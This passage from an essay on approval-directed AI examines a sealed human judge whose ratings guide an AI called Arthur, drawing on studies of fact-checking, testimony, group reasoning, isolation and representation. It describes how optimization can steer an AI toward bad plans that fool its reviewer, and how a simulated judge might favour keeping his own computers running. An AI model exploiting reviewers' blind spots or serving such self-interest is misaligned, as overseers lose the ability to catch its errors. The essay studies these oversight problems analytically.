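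Easy access to sources seems to matter. Warren and colleagues mention an earlier question-answering study in which people clicked on source links only 22–28% of the time. A large library that Hugh has to search may therefore help him less than two relevant pages attached to the briefing, although somebody would have to choose those pages.

These results show what people find useful, which may differ from what makes them accurate. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured accuracy on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. They compared each rating with a label from high-quality human raters. In the first experiment, 475 people rated the sentences without an AI assistant but were free to search online:

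| Who rated the sentences | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Individual people, searching online | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of those people | 80.6% |
| AI rater with a search engine | 87.7% |
| AI rater, with people taking the sentences it was unsure of | 89.3% |
| The same, with the people also shown evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

Access to the internet evidently does not make someone a good checker. The average person who had it was still wrong about one sentence in four, and a model with a search engine did much better. People were still useful where the model was unsure. On the 280 sentences in which the model had least confidence, their majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the model.

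Jain and colleagues then tried ten ways of giving people the AI's help. When people saw its explanation, verdict and confidence, they trusted it too much. Showing them only search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This produced a rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, or about 38 sentences out of 1,918. If the same 280 sentences went to people in both cases, all 38 were among them, which would be a large improvement on the hardest part of the task. This is a reason to put the weather report in Hugh's briefing and leave out Arthur's opinion of it.

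As people improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the assistance that included the AI's opinions made them worse. If the designers let Hugh rate a few hundred practice convoys before taking his snapshot, the best briefing for him might differ from the best one for a beginner.

Neither experiment had a group with no access to sources, so neither measures how much accuracy a judge loses without them. Older experiments on debate, in which two sides argue before a judge, come closer to measuring this, because some of them kept the judge from reading a text that the debaters had read. Jain and colleagues summarize that work as showing that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge does not. Hugh is in that position, but the finding is about the value of two opposed advocates, and his briefing normally has one author.

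The mistakes in these experiments also differ from the ones Hugh would face. The Gemini sentences were a realistic sample, and nobody had picked out the false ones that raters would be most likely to accept. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for safety research, argues that optimization concentrates an agent's mistakes among the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. Arthur's rule for choosing actions could have this effect even if Arthur had no intent to deceive. Suppose Arthur considers 1,000 bad plans, each with an honest-looking briefing, and Hugh would see through 99% of them. Ten would still get past him, and if he rated even one of those above every good plan, Arthur would choose a bad plan every time.

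## Judging without other people

Outside the room, Hugh might make three phone calls about the convoy. A driver who has crossed the pass forty times tells him that the third bend always ices over first, which he can't check but has good reason to believe. A friend listens to his plan and points out that the trucks also have to come back. One of the drivers on tonight's list says she will go only if a tow truck follows.

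The experienced driver gives Hugh testimony, and the friend criticizes his reasoning. The third call, with tonight's driver, may also tell him something useful, but its main purpose is to let her speak about a decision that puts her at risk. A library can replace some of the testimony, since the experienced driver could have written down what she knows about the bends. It might also include a checklist that reminds Hugh of the return journey, but it can't give tonight's driver a chance to speak about the decision.

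### Believing what one cannot check

Most people depend on testimony for far more than road conditions. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists beliefs he holds without evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them, but not for all. He argues that these beliefs can still be rational. If A has good evidence for a claim, and B has good reasons to think so, then B has good reasons to believe the claim, even if B could not understand A's evidence. But B's reasons are about A and do not strengthen the case for the claim itself. If ten people believe the driver's report of ice on the third bend, the driver is still the only one who has seen it.

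Hardwig considers thinking everything through for oneself a romantic ideal. In Hardwig's view, someone who tried to avoid relying on any expert would end up with crude, untested beliefs and be less rational as a result. This is a reason for Hugh not to use his time in the room that way.

Experts are in the same position. Hardwig describes a particle physics experiment whose report had 99 authors. The equipment took about 50 person-years of work, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. One group then spent about 60 more analysing roughly a third of the data. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the report. Hardwig says that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the community knows it and no single member does.

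Hugh's starting state includes the trust he has already placed in other people, so he still believes that smoking causes cancer after the door closes. But he can no longer decide whom else to trust. Suppose the briefing quotes an engineer he has never heard of, who says the brakes are sound. Outside, he could ask other engineers about her. Hardwig points out that this only replaces reliance on one expert with reliance on several, but people without training usually rank experts this way.

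A layperson can also reasonably reject an expert's opinion because the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig thinks these reasons matter more to outsiders than to fellow experts, who can test the argument itself. Hugh can use them only if he knows something about the engineer. If she owns the trucks and wrote the briefing, she may have left out that she owns them.

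Hardwig's argument depends partly on human limits, because "intellect is too small and life too short" to check everything. Hugh, in Christiano's 2012 proposal, has a century and an unlimited computer, so he could learn a lot of engineering. But Hardwig suspected that he might never master the mathematics behind relativity, however long he tried. Hugh also can't find out through study what the engineer saw when she looked at the brakes this afternoon.

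### A hearing for the driver

The driver on tonight's list may know nothing about the pass that Hugh doesn't already know. Many people would still think he should hear her before risking her life. Courts hear the parties partly because their evidence improves the ruling, but they also hear parties whose cases are hopeless.

The designers could put a statement from her in the briefing. That would give Hugh her information and arguments, but it is doubtful whether it would give her a hearing. Arthur only predicts how a hypothetical Hugh would rate the convoy after reading her statement, so possibly no human ever reads it.

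If a hearing matters only because it can change the decision, she loses nothing when Arthur predicts Hugh accurately, because her words affect the outcome just as they would if he had read them. This argument is persuasive for the thousands of small decisions on which nobody expects to be consulted, but less so when the decision sends her onto an icy road, because she might also want to know Hugh's reasons or correct him if he misunderstood her. If Hugh were really in the room, he could read her statement and write an answer for her to see when the door opened, but her correction would come too late for that episode.

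### Reasoning alone and in groups

The friend who mentioned the return journey told Hugh only what he already knew. Psychologists have measured how much this kind of reminder helps, using puzzles that contain all the information needed to solve them.

The best known is the Wason selection task. In a typical version, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is the A and the 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, which cannot break the rule whatever is on its other side.

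Moshman and Geil (1998) found that about 9% of people solved the task alone, compared with 70% of groups that discussed it. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) reports that later experiments also found large differences, with success rates of 9% alone and 50% in groups for Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), and 20% and 63% for Mercier and colleagues (2016).

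Groups might do better just because they are more likely to include someone who knows the answer. But if each of five people has an independent 9% chance of solving the task, at least one of them will do so in only 38% of groups:

1 − 0.91⁵ ≈ 0.38

A success rate of 70% suggests that discussion helps people find an answer none of them had at the start. Moshman and Geil credited the improvement to group members reasoning together rather than to imitation or peer pressure.

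The other people need not be trying to help. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, Maciejovsky and Budescu replaced discussion with competitive auctions. Participants learned as much as they did in ordinary groups, and they applied what they had learned to new problems. Maciejovsky and Budescu concluded that this happened because people pooled information and got feedback from their payoffs. A sealed Hugh has nobody to pool information with, and he gives his rating before he can find out how the convoy fared. He could still practise with other people before the designers take his snapshot, and he might keep some of the benefit.

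Groups do not improve every kind of reasoning. Massolo and colleagues gave 239 Argentinian students eight short arguments and asked whether each conclusion followed logically. People working alone got 5.70 right on average, and groups of three to five got 6.07. The groups did better on valid arguments but worse on invalid ones with believable conclusions. In one of these, the premises were that no writers are actresses and that some famous women are actresses, and the conclusion was that some writers are not famous women. This is no doubt true, but it does not follow from the premises. People working alone judged such arguments correctly about 61% of the time, and groups about 50%.

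These comparisons are less certain than the number of students suggests. The statistical tests treated all 120 people in the group condition as separate results, but each group gave one shared answer, so there were at most 40 independent results. In a second experiment, with 115 students, groups again did better overall but no better on invalid arguments. Perhaps nobody looks for the flaw in an argument when everybody already believes its conclusion. If so, Hugh would benefit most from talking to people who disagree with him.

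Hugh's decision is also less clear-cut than either puzzle. A friend can show him that he forgot the return journey, much as one player can show another why the 7 matters, but cannot demonstrate in the same way how much risk to the drivers the town's supplies are worth. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for consulting others about the steps in his reasoning than about how he finally weighs the supplies against the risk.

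### The case for keeping judges apart

Other people can also spread mistakes. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12, each alone in a cubicle, and answered every question five times. After each round, they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's answers for others, and nothing for the rest. They earned money only for being close to the truth, so they had no financial reason to conform.

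The students' first answers varied widely, but their geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few enormous guesses, was 174, close to the true figure of 198 murders. When students saw other people's answers, their own answers moved closer together, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate, and the truth tended to end up nearer the edge of the range of answers. These students also became more confident than those who saw no other answers.

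A simple equation connects these results:

average individual error = error of the group's average + diversity

Errors here are squared distances from the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance from the group's average. Suppose the crossing takes 10 hours, and two people guess 6 and 12. Their average is 9, so the group's error is 1, the diversity is 9 and the average individual error is 10. They compare notes and change their guesses to 8.5 and 9.5. The average is still 9 and the group's error 1, but the diversity has fallen to 0.25 and the average individual error to 1.25. Both people are now closer to the truth. But anyone who asks them will hear two similar answers and may conclude that the crossing takes about 9 hours, when the true time is outside the range of their guesses.

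Simon Farrell objected that seeing other people's answers had made individuals in the experiment more accurate. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues agreed that this could happen and used the same equation to explain why in *Reply to Farrell* (2011). They maintained that seeing each other's answers could still mislead a decision-maker who consults a team of experts and assumes the truth lies among their opinions.

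Farrell's point matters more for Hugh because Arthur uses only one judge's rating, which makes that judge's accuracy important, and in this experiment individuals did better when they saw what others thought. The findings of Lorenz and colleagues support a different arrangement, in which designers seal many judges off from one another and combine their ratings. A single sealed judge gets no help from other people and has no crowd to average out his mistakes.

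Even a panel may do better if its members can influence one another. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Groups in which everyone had equal influence did better than groups in which some people had more when the first guesses were spread fairly evenly around their average, but worse when a few guesses were far too high.

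This is easiest to see in an extreme case. Nine people guess that the crossing takes 10 hours, which is right, and one guesses 1,000. Their average is 109. If one of the nine has enough influence to supply half of the final estimate, with the average supplying the rest, the result is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 109 = 59.5

which is still bad but much closer. An influential person chosen at random is unlikely to be the one with the wild guess. (A panel could also use the median, which is 10 here, without letting anyone talk.)

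Influence can also help when nobody dominates. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) found that exchanging estimates reliably made groups more accurate in decentralized networks, where no one has much more influence than anyone else. This challenged the view that a crowd's accuracy depends on its members' independence. According to their *Reply to Bruggeman* (2017), their simulations showed that the group can improve when more accurate people give more weight to their own estimates. Suppose the right answer is 10 hours, and the guesses are 9 and 15. If the first person stays at 9 and the second moves halfway, to 12, their average falls from 12 to 10.5.

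In *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015) improved a group's estimate by picking out the people who resisted changing their answers under social influence. If judges never see one another's answers, we cannot tell which of them would have changed theirs.

All these experiments on influence used numerical questions with known answers, and in the Zurich experiment people exchanged figures without giving reasons. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if Hugh and his friend argued for an hour about whether to send the trucks. But they undermine the general claim that keeping people apart improves their judgment.

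### Colleagues inside the computer

In Christiano's 2012 proposal, Hugh could have company while staying sealed off from the world. With an unlimited computer, he could create a community of emulations, programs that reproduce the workings of particular people's minds. Christiano suggested that these could be copies of Hugh, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed by simulating worlds like Earth. Because they would all be inside the seal, the final answer would still not depend on events outside.

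Copies of Hugh are the easiest to make because he is already a program. But if they all begin in the same state, read the same briefing and have no randomness in their thinking, they will all give the same answer. Giving them different moods or books would add some variety. How much this helps depends on how often they still make the same mistakes.

Suppose n judges each estimate how long the crossing will take, and each one's error has variance σ². Let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average adds n individual variances and n(n − 1) shared terms, each equal to ρσ², and divides by n²:

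[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The second term shrinks as more judges join, but the first does not. If σ is 10 minutes and there are 100 judges, the results are:

| Correlation between errors | Standard deviation of the average | Independent judges who would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 minute | 100 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 minutes | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 minutes | 1.1 |
| 1 | 10 minutes | 1 |

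Nobody knows how strongly the errors of a person's copies would be correlated, but the copies share an upbringing, a profession and a lifetime of memories, so the correlation is probably high. If it were 0.9, even an unlimited number of copies would leave a standard deviation of about 9.5 minutes. Two different people whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it to 8.7 minutes.

Besides having their judgments averaged, copies could take on different tasks. One could argue for sending the convoy, another could argue against it, and a third could read the brake manual. A hundred Hughs working for three hours can do 300 hours of reading, and those who study different subjects will learn different things. This might partly replace the friend who noticed the return journey. But discussion probably won't correct a blind spot that all the Hughs share, just as it didn't stop believable conclusions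 from misleading the student groups.

The copies also have no new testimony. Hardwig argues that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. One Hugh can trust another who has studied the manual, but none of them has looked at the trucks. However many copies there are, everything they know about tonight's convoy must come from the briefing and what Hugh already knew, unless they can somehow find our world in a simulation.

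Dividing the work also creates problems. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* asks whether people who do not understand a mathematics textbook could solve one of its problems if each had only 15 minutes with it. It also warns that using more copies raises the chance that one will be corrupted, for example by a misleading philosophical argument, and that the corruption could then spread. If each of 100 copies reads different material and has an independent 1% chance of meeting such an argument, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If a corrupted copy repeats the argument to the others, they may be especially vulnerable because they find the same things convincing.

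Emulations of other people would add more. An emulation of the experienced driver would know about the third bend and could tell Hugh that his plan was foolish. But Hugh could not create her from his own memories, because they don't include what she knows. The designers would need to record her as they recorded him, and her knowledge would stop on the day of the recording. An emulation of tonight's driver could also speak about the risk, but the real woman in the truck would still not have spoken for herself.

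In principle, Hugh could find all these people by simulating worlds like ours. One early reader objected that no moral person would do this, because the simulated people would suffer as real people have. If Hugh agreed, he would refuse to create the colleagues who could help him most.

### Founding a society alone

Another reader thought that creating the community was far too hard for one person. Hugh would have to create emulations of people who did not yet exist in the simulation, then organize a society in which they worked well and their values did not gradually change, all while keeping his own values from changing. It might be the most difficult thing he ever attempted, and he would have no one to advise him.

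Another objection in the same discussion was that the system might behave chaotically, with small early choices about Hugh's surroundings influencing every later choice. If Hugh first creates a cautious colleague, she may persuade him to add other cautious people, and a century later their society may view convoys much less favorably than if he had begun with somebody bold. The verdict would still follow exactly from the definition, but it would depend on whom Hugh happened to think of first.

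Hugh could avoid having to reconstruct others by copying himself, but he would still have to govern the copies. He could save a snapshot of the community and restore it if something went wrong. This would help only if somebody noticed the mistake, and a society whose values had slowly changed might be satisfied with the result.

A convincing reply would probably involve setting up the group before sealing it off. The designers could record people who already work well together and know about different things, and write the group's rules with advice from outsiders. They could first test the rules on living people, by giving several similar groups the same decisions and checking whether small differences at the start led to different verdicts. They could learn something about an afternoon's discussion from such trials, but very little about a century in a simulation.

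Giving Hugh colleagues would be much more manageable in the version where he sits at a desk for three hours. Five emulated people could join him for something like an ordinary meeting, without having to found a society. But the definition would then have to specify all six people, how long each may speak, and what happens if Hugh wants to send the trucks and the other five want to keep them at home. If Hugh has the last word, the others only advise him. If they vote, Arthur holds the convoy even though Hugh approved it.

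## How confinement changes the person confined

What Hugh cares about may change slightly between entering the room and giving his rating, whoever is in there with him. In 2014 Christiano described this as a possible problem for approval-directed agents, though he thought it much less severe for them than for his 2012 proposal. If he thought about a question for a very long time, he might come to care less about the real world or become convinced that he was living in a simulation.

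Long thought can change a person's priorities without anything going wrong. Hugh might spend ten years thinking about ethics and decide that the drivers' safety matters far more than he used to believe. He might be right, but the designers could not easily tell whether he had learned something or just drifted. Christiano came to prefer a few hours at a desk, which leaves little time for learning or drift.

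A short episode gives less protection against Hugh discovering where he is than against him revising his ethics. Revising his ethics may take years, but he could notice in a minute that his computer never runs out of memory. Christiano admitted that if he found himself in a clearly hypothetical situation, his views on the moral importance of hypothetical people would change, since he would be one of them.

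Even an ordinary desk might not reassure Hugh. Suppose he knows that for every real afternoon at this desk, computers run 999 simulated ones that feel identical. He should then think it 99.9% likely that he is in a simulation. This need not affect his rating of the convoy, because a simulated Hugh's rating can still decide what happens to real trucks. But it would do harm if he also concluded that the trucks were imaginary and stopped worrying about the storm.

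### Resentment, comfort and distraction

A critic of Christiano's 2012 essay worried about how Hugh would react to confinement. The critic asked Christiano to imagine being kidnapped, put in a box and told to spend the rest of his life on an obvious moral question, such as whether to cure Brad of cancer. The critic argued that Christiano might grow resentful, become mentally ill after the first ten years and give the wrong answer out of spite, and that a simulated copy of his brain would feel the same way.

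The critic also doubted some obvious remedies. The designers could not just cut out whatever parts of the brain produce boredom and resentment. Entertainment might distract the person from the question or change his values. And if the simulation stopped as soon as he answered, he might think mainly about his impending death.

Christiano replied that the person could use the unlimited computer to make his surroundings extremely pleasant. This answers the complaint about the box well, but it means the person whose values the designers want to preserve must first design a world to live in.

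The critic next objected that small early choices in building a world might lead to any outcome, and that the work might change the person's character, much as an untested psychedelic drug might. Someone with complete control over his surroundings would also have plenty of reasons to put off the question indefinitely. The critic imagined him creating an attractive companion, and things getting worse from there. The critic conceded that the result might still be "good enough" and suggested checking it against some basic tests of sanity.

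Most of these objections are much weaker if Hugh spends only an afternoon in the room. Many people work alone for three hours without coming to hate their employers. Hugh doesn't have to build anything, because the designers can give him furniture and food. He could waste the time playing solitaire and rate one convoy carelessly, but he couldn't put off the work for a century.

The shorter time also limits drift. Suppose two copies of Hugh start in slightly different moods, and the difference between their opinions doubles every month. After ten months the difference would be about a thousand times as large, but after three hours it would have grown by only 0.3%. Opinions surely don't diverge this regularly, and one alarming sentence could drive the two Hughs' opinions apart in a minute. But the designers can study the effects of an afternoon's confinement on volunteers, which they can't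 do for a century's.

The objection about death gets stronger. The Hugh of the 2012 example has a hundred years before his simulation ends, whereas a simulated Hugh who starts at two o'clock has until five. If the simulation ends when he answers, he has a reason to delay. The designers could remove that reason by always running the full three hours, but they would still be ending the simulation at five. (A Hugh in a physical room just goes home.)

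Hugh could also become spiteful in less than ten years. If he objects to the whole arrangement as soon as he understands it, he might rate every action 0. Resetting him would not help, because the next Hugh would start with the same memories and probably raise the same objection. Every action would then have the same rating, and Arthur would have no basis for choosing between them.

### What happens to people left alone

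The best-known research on isolated people began at McGill University in Montreal in 1951. According to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, the psychologist Woodburn Heron paid student volunteers $20 a day to stay in bed in a small, soundproofed, air-conditioned room. They wore translucent goggles that showed them only a foggy glow, and cardboard gauntlets over thick gloves. Heron's interest was partly practical, since people who watch radar screens for hours often miss things.

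Bexton, Heron and Scott reported in 1954 that students did worse on several mental tests after this treatment. The students also described intense visual imagery, difficulty concentrating, and confusion about where they were and what time it was. Orne and Scheibe (1964) summarize these findings and note that other researchers got similar results by confining people in tank-type respirators or immersing them in water at body temperature. A few studies, however, found little effect.

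The McGill results are evidence against keeping a judge in an empty room more than against sealing him off. The McGill cubicle took away almost all variety in what the students saw and touched. A judge wearing goggles would be a poor choice for rating convoys, but the seal doesn't require them. Hugh's room has to keep out only the influence of current events, so it can contain a bright lamp, a shelf of novels and a thousand hours of music.

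Orne and Scheibe's own experiment used a room much more like Hugh's. They left 20 male students, one at a time, in a quiet, well-lit room with a large desk and two comfortable chairs. Each student had water, a sandwich, and about 2,000 sheets of numbers that he could add up if he liked. He could hear voices, cars and birds. After four hours, the experimenter came back.

The two groups of ten differed in how the experimenter introduced the room. For one group, he wore a white coat, took a medical history and kept a tray of drugs labelled "Emergency Tray" in plain view. He told these students that a doctor was at hand and showed them a red button marked "Emergency Alarm". For the other group, he wore business clothes and explained that they were controls in a study of sensory deprivation. They could get out by knocking on the window. He asked both groups to report any hallucinations or confusion.

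The students who had seen the emergency equipment grew restless after the first hour. Some said the walls were wavering or objects on the desk were moving. One pressed the button and gave "disorganization of senses" as one of his reasons. The controls mostly looked relaxed, although one became upset and knocked on the window three minutes before the end. On 13 of 14 test measures, the groups differed in the direction that earlier deprivation studies would predict. Six of the differences passed a lenient significance test, when chance alone would be expected to produce only one or two.

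Each group had only ten students, so the exact figures mean little. The experimenter also knew which group each student was in when he interviewed them about their symptoms. The controls had expectations too, and may have stayed calm partly because they knew they were controls. Orne and Scheibe showed that some of the complaints reported at McGill could appear in an ordinary room when people had reason to expect them, but they did not claim to have explained the McGill results.

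The controls suggest that a person can spend four hours alone at a desk without much distress, but the designers have to be careful about what happens before the door closes. Both groups had nearly the same room, e, but the introduction gave them different starting states, s. If the designers screen Hugh for psychiatric problems and show him an alarm button just before they record him, every later Hugh will begin the afternoon expecting something terrible. He might then be more afraid of the mountain pass, though the experiment tested skills such as tracing a star in a mirror, not judgments of risk.

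Expectations about isolation have also changed. Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill (1991), in *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues*, revisited the Orne and Scheibe experiment because many people had come to regard restricted stimulation as beneficial. Hugh might therefore have expected a quiet room to harm him in 1964 but to help him in 1991.

More recent experiments have measured what people want after a few hours without company. In *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, people felt lonelier and wanted social contact more than they did at baseline, and both feelings grew with each hour alone. Compared with baseline, loneliness rose by an extra 1.7 points an hour during isolation, and hunger rose by an extra 9.4 points an hour when the same people went without food on another occasion. At those rates, three hours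 would add about 5 points of loneliness or 28 points of hunger. For a single afternoon, the designers should probably worry about Hugh's hunger before his loneliness.

Mild loneliness could still affect his judgment. *Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning* describes an experiment in which adolescents spent three to four hours alone, once with media and once without, and did tasks for rewards at the end of each session. In one task, they decided whether to complete trials that required either a hard or an easy effort and offered either four points or one. Isolation was associated with seeking rewards more and learning more from them. Perhaps an isolated Hugh would likewise care more about getting the supplies through and less about the harm done on the journey. But a task about earning points for oneself is weak evidence about how an adult would weigh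 other people's lives.

The effects of long isolation may differ from those of short isolation in kind as well as degree. The review *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss* discusses a study in which people isolated for a short time showed midbrain activity similar to that of people who had fasted, which the researchers compared to craving. The response was weaker in people who were already chronically lonely, and the review also reports dampened activity in brain regions involved in motivation. So the designers could not safely predict the effects of a century alone by scaling up those of an afternoon. The results also suggest that a lonely judge and a sociable one might react differently to the same three hours of isolation.

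### Telling Hugh where he is

The students in these experiments at least knew they were in an experiment. A hypothetical Hugh may not know his situation, and the designers have to decide whether to tell him.

Psychologists have faced a similar problem for decades. In a 1962 paper, which he looked back on in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1979), Martin Orne described people in experiments as active participants whose view of the whole situation can profoundly affect how they behave. Participants who know what a study is about may act differently as a result. Orne (1969), in *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*, noted that psychologists had often resorted to "ingenious, sometimes even diabolical" tricks to hide the purpose of their studies. The drawback of such deception is that participants respond to a situation that doesn't exist.

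Suppose the designers deceive Hugh into thinking it is an ordinary Tuesday and he is at his own desk. The convoy in his briefing is real, so he seems to have all the facts he needs to rate it. It is noon, and the trucks leave at eight. Hugh approves because he intends to check the forecast at six and call the drivers back if it is bad.

Nobody will check the forecast at six, because the hypothetical Hugh will no longer exist and the real one is on the beach and has never heard of the convoy. The lie was only about where the hypothetical Hugh was, but it gave him a false belief about what he could do next. With the values and the 30% chance of a storm used earlier to calculate the value of a lookup, he thinks his plan is worth 0.7, but he has actually approved sending the trucks without a forecast, which is worth −0.5. If he had known the truth, he would have given his highest rating to a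 plan that included the check.

Deception may also be hard to keep up. Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a person who sees 100,000 coin tosses spell out a meaningful question about the methodology of science. The person might correctly infer that "something fishy is going on". The chance of getting any particular sequence is about 1 in 10^30,103, so even if Hugh thinks the chance of a colleague playing such a trick is only one in a million, a trick is by far the better explanation. QACI puts Hugh in almost this position when he finds a readable question in a file that should contain noise. He knows about the plan, so he can also work out that he is in the altered history.

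Christiano hoped the person would keep behaving sensibly, but thought this was hard to predict and essentially impossible to test. He may have been a little too pessimistic, since designers could plant a question in a real volunteer's random file, so that the volunteer saw the same thing as the hypothetical Hugh, and watch what happened. But the test would work properly only once, because the volunteer would then suspect later files. It also wouldn't show how the volunteer might behave if he really believed his whole world was hypothetical.

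Telling Hugh the truth avoids false beliefs but gives him new things to think about. He might take more care, knowing that Arthur will act on his rating. He might also wonder whether the drivers exist, resent the people who put him there, or try to bargain with them through his ratings.

As a compromise, the designers could tell him before recording him that he will sit at this desk many times, that some sessions will be simulated, and that some briefings will describe real convoys while others are practice. Everything he believed would then be true, though he could not tell whether a given session or briefing was real.

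In principle, this uncertainty should not change which action he prefers. Let q be the chance that the convoy is real. If a practice session has no consequences, sending is worth q × V(send) and holding is worth q × V(hold), where V is the value each would have with real trucks. Both values are multiplied by the same q, so the same action is better for any q above zero.

Doubt about whether the convoy is real could affect how hard Hugh works, though. Let q be the probability that it is real. Suppose that careful thought would improve the result by 0.7 if the convoy is real, and that Hugh dislikes the effort as much as a loss of 0.05. The effort is worthwhile only if 0.7q is greater than 0.05, which means q must be above about 7%. If he thinks that 99 sessions in 100 are practice, he may only glance at the briefing. The designers would want a fairly high proportion of real convoys, or a judge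 who takes pride in his work.

### The judge's own interests

If Hugh really spends three hours in a physical room, the designers owe him at least what any employer would, such as lunch and the freedom to leave. Their obligations to a simulated Hugh depend partly on whether anyone runs the simulation.

If Arthur only reasons about what Hugh would say, as Christiano's definitions allow, no one sits alone in a room. But the distinction between reasoning about Hugh and simulating him becomes less clear as the reasoning becomes more detailed. If Arthur worked out every thought Hugh would have between two o'clock and five, it might be hard to say what the calculation lacked that a simulation would have.

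If Arthur runs the simulation, it might create someone who can be bored, lonely or frightened. Philosophers disagree about whether a computer program could have experiences, but Arthur might run so many simulations that even a modest chance would matter. If Arthur considers 1,000 actions a day and runs a separate three-hour session for each, that comes to 3,000 hours of confinement a day, the same as for 125 people who never leave their rooms. Arthur would also end 1,000 sessions a day, and the Hugh in each one might have preferred to go on.

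The real Hugh can agree to the confinement before the designers record him, and each simulated Hugh will remember agreeing. But volunteers sometimes change their minds after they start. Even in the Orne and Scheibe experiment, where the students only had to spend four hours in an ordinary room, two of the 20 asked to leave early. A simulated Hugh should probably be able to stop too, and the experiment suggests giving him a door handle rather than a red alarm button.

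If the judge can leave, the definition must specify a rating for sessions he doesn't finish. If an unfinished session counts as 0, Arthur will avoid any action whose briefing tends to upset the judge, including perhaps a necessary rescue. If the session restarts from the same snapshot, the judge will probably leave again at the same point. The designers could instead have Arthur consult the real Hugh, which would be slow, but Hugh could go home afterwards.

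Hugh's interests could also affect his ratings. Suppose the town's hospital is short of electricity, and Arthur is considering shutting down the computers that simulate Hugh so the hospital can use their power. If the simulated Hugh knows he is running on those computers, he has a personal stake in the decision that the Hugh on the beach lacks. An early reader of the 2012 proposal worried more broadly that if people's values turn out to be largely selfish, the simulated people might eventually direct the AI to serve them instead of the people outside.

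Another reader pointed out that selfishness might not be necessary. If simulated people count as much as everyone else and there are far more of them, an impartial AI might devote most of its resources to them. The reader disliked that conclusion but also disliked giving people less weight just because they were in a machine.

Hugh has fewer opportunities to favour himself in an afternoon than he would in a century, and the convoy gives him almost none. The designers could use a different judge for decisions about his own simulation. But if that judge is also simulated on the same computers, she will have the same stake in keeping them on.

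## Whether the sealed judge still represents the person

A simulated Hugh who worries about his own electricity supply would be a poor stand-in for the Hugh on the beach. But even a Hugh with nothing at stake needs some connection to the man on the beach before Arthur can act on his ratings in that man's name. The argument that he has one rests on three premises:

1. When the episode begins, the judge has the person's memories, beliefs and values.
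2. The ratings he gives inside express dispositions that the person has outside.
3. Those ratings have authority over what others do on the person's behalf.

If all three are true, the approval function represents the person. But "represents" has several meanings, and the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished some of them in her 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, what she called descriptive representation depends on resemblance, and people judge it by how accurate that resemblance is. Authorization depends on how the representative got the position and sets no standard for what he does in it.

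The sealed judge resembles Hugh because he shares Hugh's memories and dispositions, but his authority to represent Hugh needs a separate argument. Hugh's twin brother may resemble him closely without having any right to sign his contracts, and a solicitor with the proper form can sign them even if she and Hugh have never agreed about anything. The sealed judge is much more like the brother, since he would resemble Hugh just as well if Hugh had never heard of him.

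*Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* notes that German uses *vertreten* for representing someone by acting on their behalf and *darstellen* for representing someone by portraying them. A portrayal also presents its subject *as* something. An approval function portrays Hugh as he is when he is alone with a briefing, which may be accurate but shows him only in an unusual situation.

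### Which Hugh the designers copied

Designers can copy Hugh only as he is at one moment. Suppose they record him in 2026, when he thinks experienced drivers may decide for themselves how much risk to take. He rates sending the trucks over an icy but passable road 0.6, and holding them 0.5. In 2029 a friend of his dies on the pass, and a year later he would rate the same trip 0.4. The copy in the room still rates it 0.6, so Arthur sends the trucks. The function represents Hugh as he was in 2026 very well, but it doesn't represent the later Hugh, who has to live with the decision.

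A briefing can correct the old copy's factual beliefs, as with the tunnel, more easily than it can change his values. It can mention the friend's death, but reading about it probably won't change him as much as a year of missing his friend changed Hugh. The designers could tell him that Hugh now opposes such trips. He might defer to his later self, or he might decide that his later self had lost his nerve.

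Using the newest copy isn't always right either. In the month after the funeral, Hugh might refuse every convoy and later be glad that nobody had listened. Each new recording also lets outside events affect the ratings again, because whatever has happened to Hugh since the last one becomes part of his starting state, and Arthur will have caused some of it. Arthur considers only the current judge's ratings, so it has no reason to arrange a more lenient judge for next year, but a year of uneventful crossings might make Hugh more lenient anyway.

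Some decisions also determine who Hugh will become. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, begins with choices such as whether to lead a religious or a secular life. Whichever life a person chooses, she will come to value some of the things that belong to it. A copy of Hugh from before such a choice doesn't have the values of either future Hugh. This hardly matters for tonight's convoy, but it would matter if he asked Arthur whether to leave haulage and enter a monastery.

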